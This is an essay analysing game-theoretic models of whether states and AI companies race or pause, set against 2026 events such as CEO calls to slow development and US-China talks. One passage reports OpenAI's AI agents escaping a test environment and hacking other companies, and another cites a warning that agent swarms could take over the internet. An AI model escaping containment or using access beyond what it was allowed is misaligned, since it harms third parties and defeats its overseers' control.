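A mutual pause is an equilibrium when a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. RAND's condition for restraint similarly requires a large enough shared harm. A state should pause alone, however, only if a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. In the wide range between these thresholds, each state does best by copying the other, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. A state in that range could sincerely favor a moratorium and still refuse to go first.

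These thresholds depend on how much a small advantage counts. In the table, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. If luck matters more, so that racing raises it only to 68 percent, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues take this to mean that states race more when they are sure what it takes to build superintelligence. They also describe the uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations one state always wins.

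If they are right, a nearer date could encourage racing for reasons unrelated to discounting, since states will probably learn what superintelligence requires as they get closer to it. But states may also come to fear it more, and the model doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

The leader has less to lose from a pause. If it would win 73 percent of the time when both states make the same choice, it accepts a mutual pause once a catastrophe is 0.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard accepts one only once a catastrophe is 2.8 times as bad as a safe win is good. Giving the loser a share of the benefits makes both states more willing to pause.

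The model has no dates, since the states choose only once. Its "pause" is also weaker than the ban many campaigners want, because one state still builds superintelligence, only more safely. Roussel and colleagues think a real moratorium is becoming more likely because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly polls, open letters and the safety institutes founded since 2023, which show that people are worried but not how they weigh a catastrophe against winning.

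### Why the models disagree

| Model | If one actor holds back | Can others tell? | Effect of greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Its rival deploys anyway | Only with reliable monitoring | Doesn't deter a first move |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Its rivals continue, but may slow down | If its commitment is believable | Firms may race at an expected loss |
| Roussel and colleagues | A catastrophe becomes less likely | No, both choose at the same time | Makes a mutual pause possible, then a lone one |
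| Fudenberg and Koh | Its rival stops too, once the danger is high enough and it learns of the stop | At once or after a delay | Firms stop earlier, if stopping ends the danger |

The first two models apply best when an actor is one of many, or thinks a rival is about to finish. Its own restraint would then do little to prevent a catastrophe, so it has little reason to give up its chance of winning. The other two apply best to a few leaders that can respond to each other. An actor that goes from being one of a few leaders to one of many, perhaps because other companies have caught up, could become less willing to hold back without changing its mind about the danger or the date.

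In most of these results, an actor's own expected date has no direct effect on whether it races. An early date matters because it leaves less time for safety work and for discovering whether a rival has stopped, and because that rival may be close to finishing.

### What people who expected AGI soon did in 2026

In 2026, many people who thought very powerful AI was close asked for a slower pace, which makes that year a test of whether such beliefs lead to racing or restraint. Some wanted restraint only if others also held back (conditional restraint), while a few acts of restraint didn't depend on what others did (unilateral restraint).

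| Month | What happened | Type of restraint | Words or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The heads of two AI companies favored a pause if all competitors paused | Conditional | Words |
| February | Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own | Less unilateral restraint | Action |
| July | AI company employees asked for tools to slow AI down | Conditional | Words |
| July | OpenAI paused training after a security breach | Unilateral | Action |
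| September | Leaders of the biggest companies endorsed a slower pace | Mostly conditional | Words |
| November | Amodei proposed legal limits on all leading companies | Conditional | Words |

At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so," according to Fudenberg and Koh. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

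Anthropic's decision the next month is consistent with that view. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the organizers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision as evidence. In the moratorium model, even a state willing to join a mutual pause does better by racing if its rival races. But if Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right that rivals respond to believable commitments, Anthropic also gave up a possible way to slow its competitors.

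In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), describes intense pressure on companies and countries "not to unilaterally slow". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. This is what one would expect from people who thought coordination was the obstacle to slowing down.

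The same month, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its training. Altman also said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

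Tan's model implies that a limited disaster of this kind won't slow a race, because it leaves the winner's prize unchanged. OpenAI's pause could still fit the model, because a company whose agents break into other firms can face lawsuits and lose customers. These costs fall on that company alone, and Tan finds that private costs discourage early deployment. A better test of the model would be whether OpenAI's competitors also paused in response.

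### Did a nearer date cause the call to slow down?

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, all expressed support.

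Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. In February, he had guessed that the "country of geniuses" was one to three years away. If the danger could come in six months and the main prize a year or more later, developers have a clear reason to slow down first. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the disaster rate would rise before most of the profit arrived.

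This is good evidence that expecting danger soon can make someone want restraint, because Amodei gave the pace of progress as a reason. It is weaker evidence that the date alone was responsible, because the July breach and similar incidents gave company leaders new reasons to think AI was dangerous, whenever AGI might arrive. The summer's events changed both the expected speed of AI progress and the expected risk, just as Hiroshima changed both the threat and the prospects for a Soviet bomb.

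It also isn't evidence that expecting the prize soon makes anyone slow down alone. Amodei warned in his essay that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers, which is close to Tan's assumption that someone else will build it anyway. On September 4, the state lawmakers who led the drafting of three AI safety laws had also called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing development, according to a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

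In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks and let outside evaluators work inside their offices, and the government could block dangerous training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The evaluators could help others learn sooner that a company has broken the rules. Without them, a company could secretly start using its new model this way immediately, and its competitors might not find out until the next model appeared.

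### Sincere, or regulatory capture?

The companies kept spending while their leaders asked for limits, and by November Anthropic had commitments worth $900 billion. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* contrasts the vice president's remark with the fact that no company seems willing to slow down.

The spending doesn't prove that the leaders were insincere. An actor that would stop only if its rivals did has the same reason to prepare for a race as one that would never stop, at least until there is an agreement. A public call for a common slowdown doesn't prove sincerity either, because the speaker gives up little unless others accept.

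Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a related objection to the September essay. Karpf accepts that a race driven by commercial incentives is dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares.

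The moratorium model offers some support for the suspicion, because the leader in it gives up less by pausing than the laggard does. But a company can benefit from a rule and also believe it is necessary. In the UChicago Harris summary, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

A rule's details are better evidence than its author's motives. The proposed wait would bind the company with the strongest model first, an odd choice for a leader trying to hold others back. But if every company had to wait at the same level of capability, the leader would keep its lead. Costly audits might also be easier for a large company to afford than for a small one. The clearest sign of sincerity would be for a leader to accept a disadvantage before any other company had agreed to one, for example by letting outsiders verify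 that it had delayed a model. Amodei's November essay lists voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken toward the proposed principles.

Not all politicians have welcomed the appeals. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that officials and lawmakers in Washington were losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability. On the same day around the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked again for strict limits.

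### What the United States and China have agreed

Even a strict American law would bind only some competitors. If the best Chinese models are a few months behind, two waits of 60 to 90 days could use up most or all of the American lead unless Chinese companies waited too. An American government that fears losing that lead has a reason to make its restraint depend on China's.

After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

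American leaders discussed limits with their main rival even though they had come to speak of superintelligence as a prize that could decide everything. This counts somewhat against the idea that expecting superintelligence soon leads only to racing. But the talks required little of either government, and both could continue to race during them.

An incident channel may build some trust, but neither side can learn from it whether the other has stopped training a more powerful model. Better monitoring could reveal this, though Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that if the two sides trust each other very little, moderately fast news might encourage each to wait for the other to stop first. A promise to keep AI under human control doesn't require either side to slow down, so even a government that kept it perfectly would give its rival little reason to stop racing.
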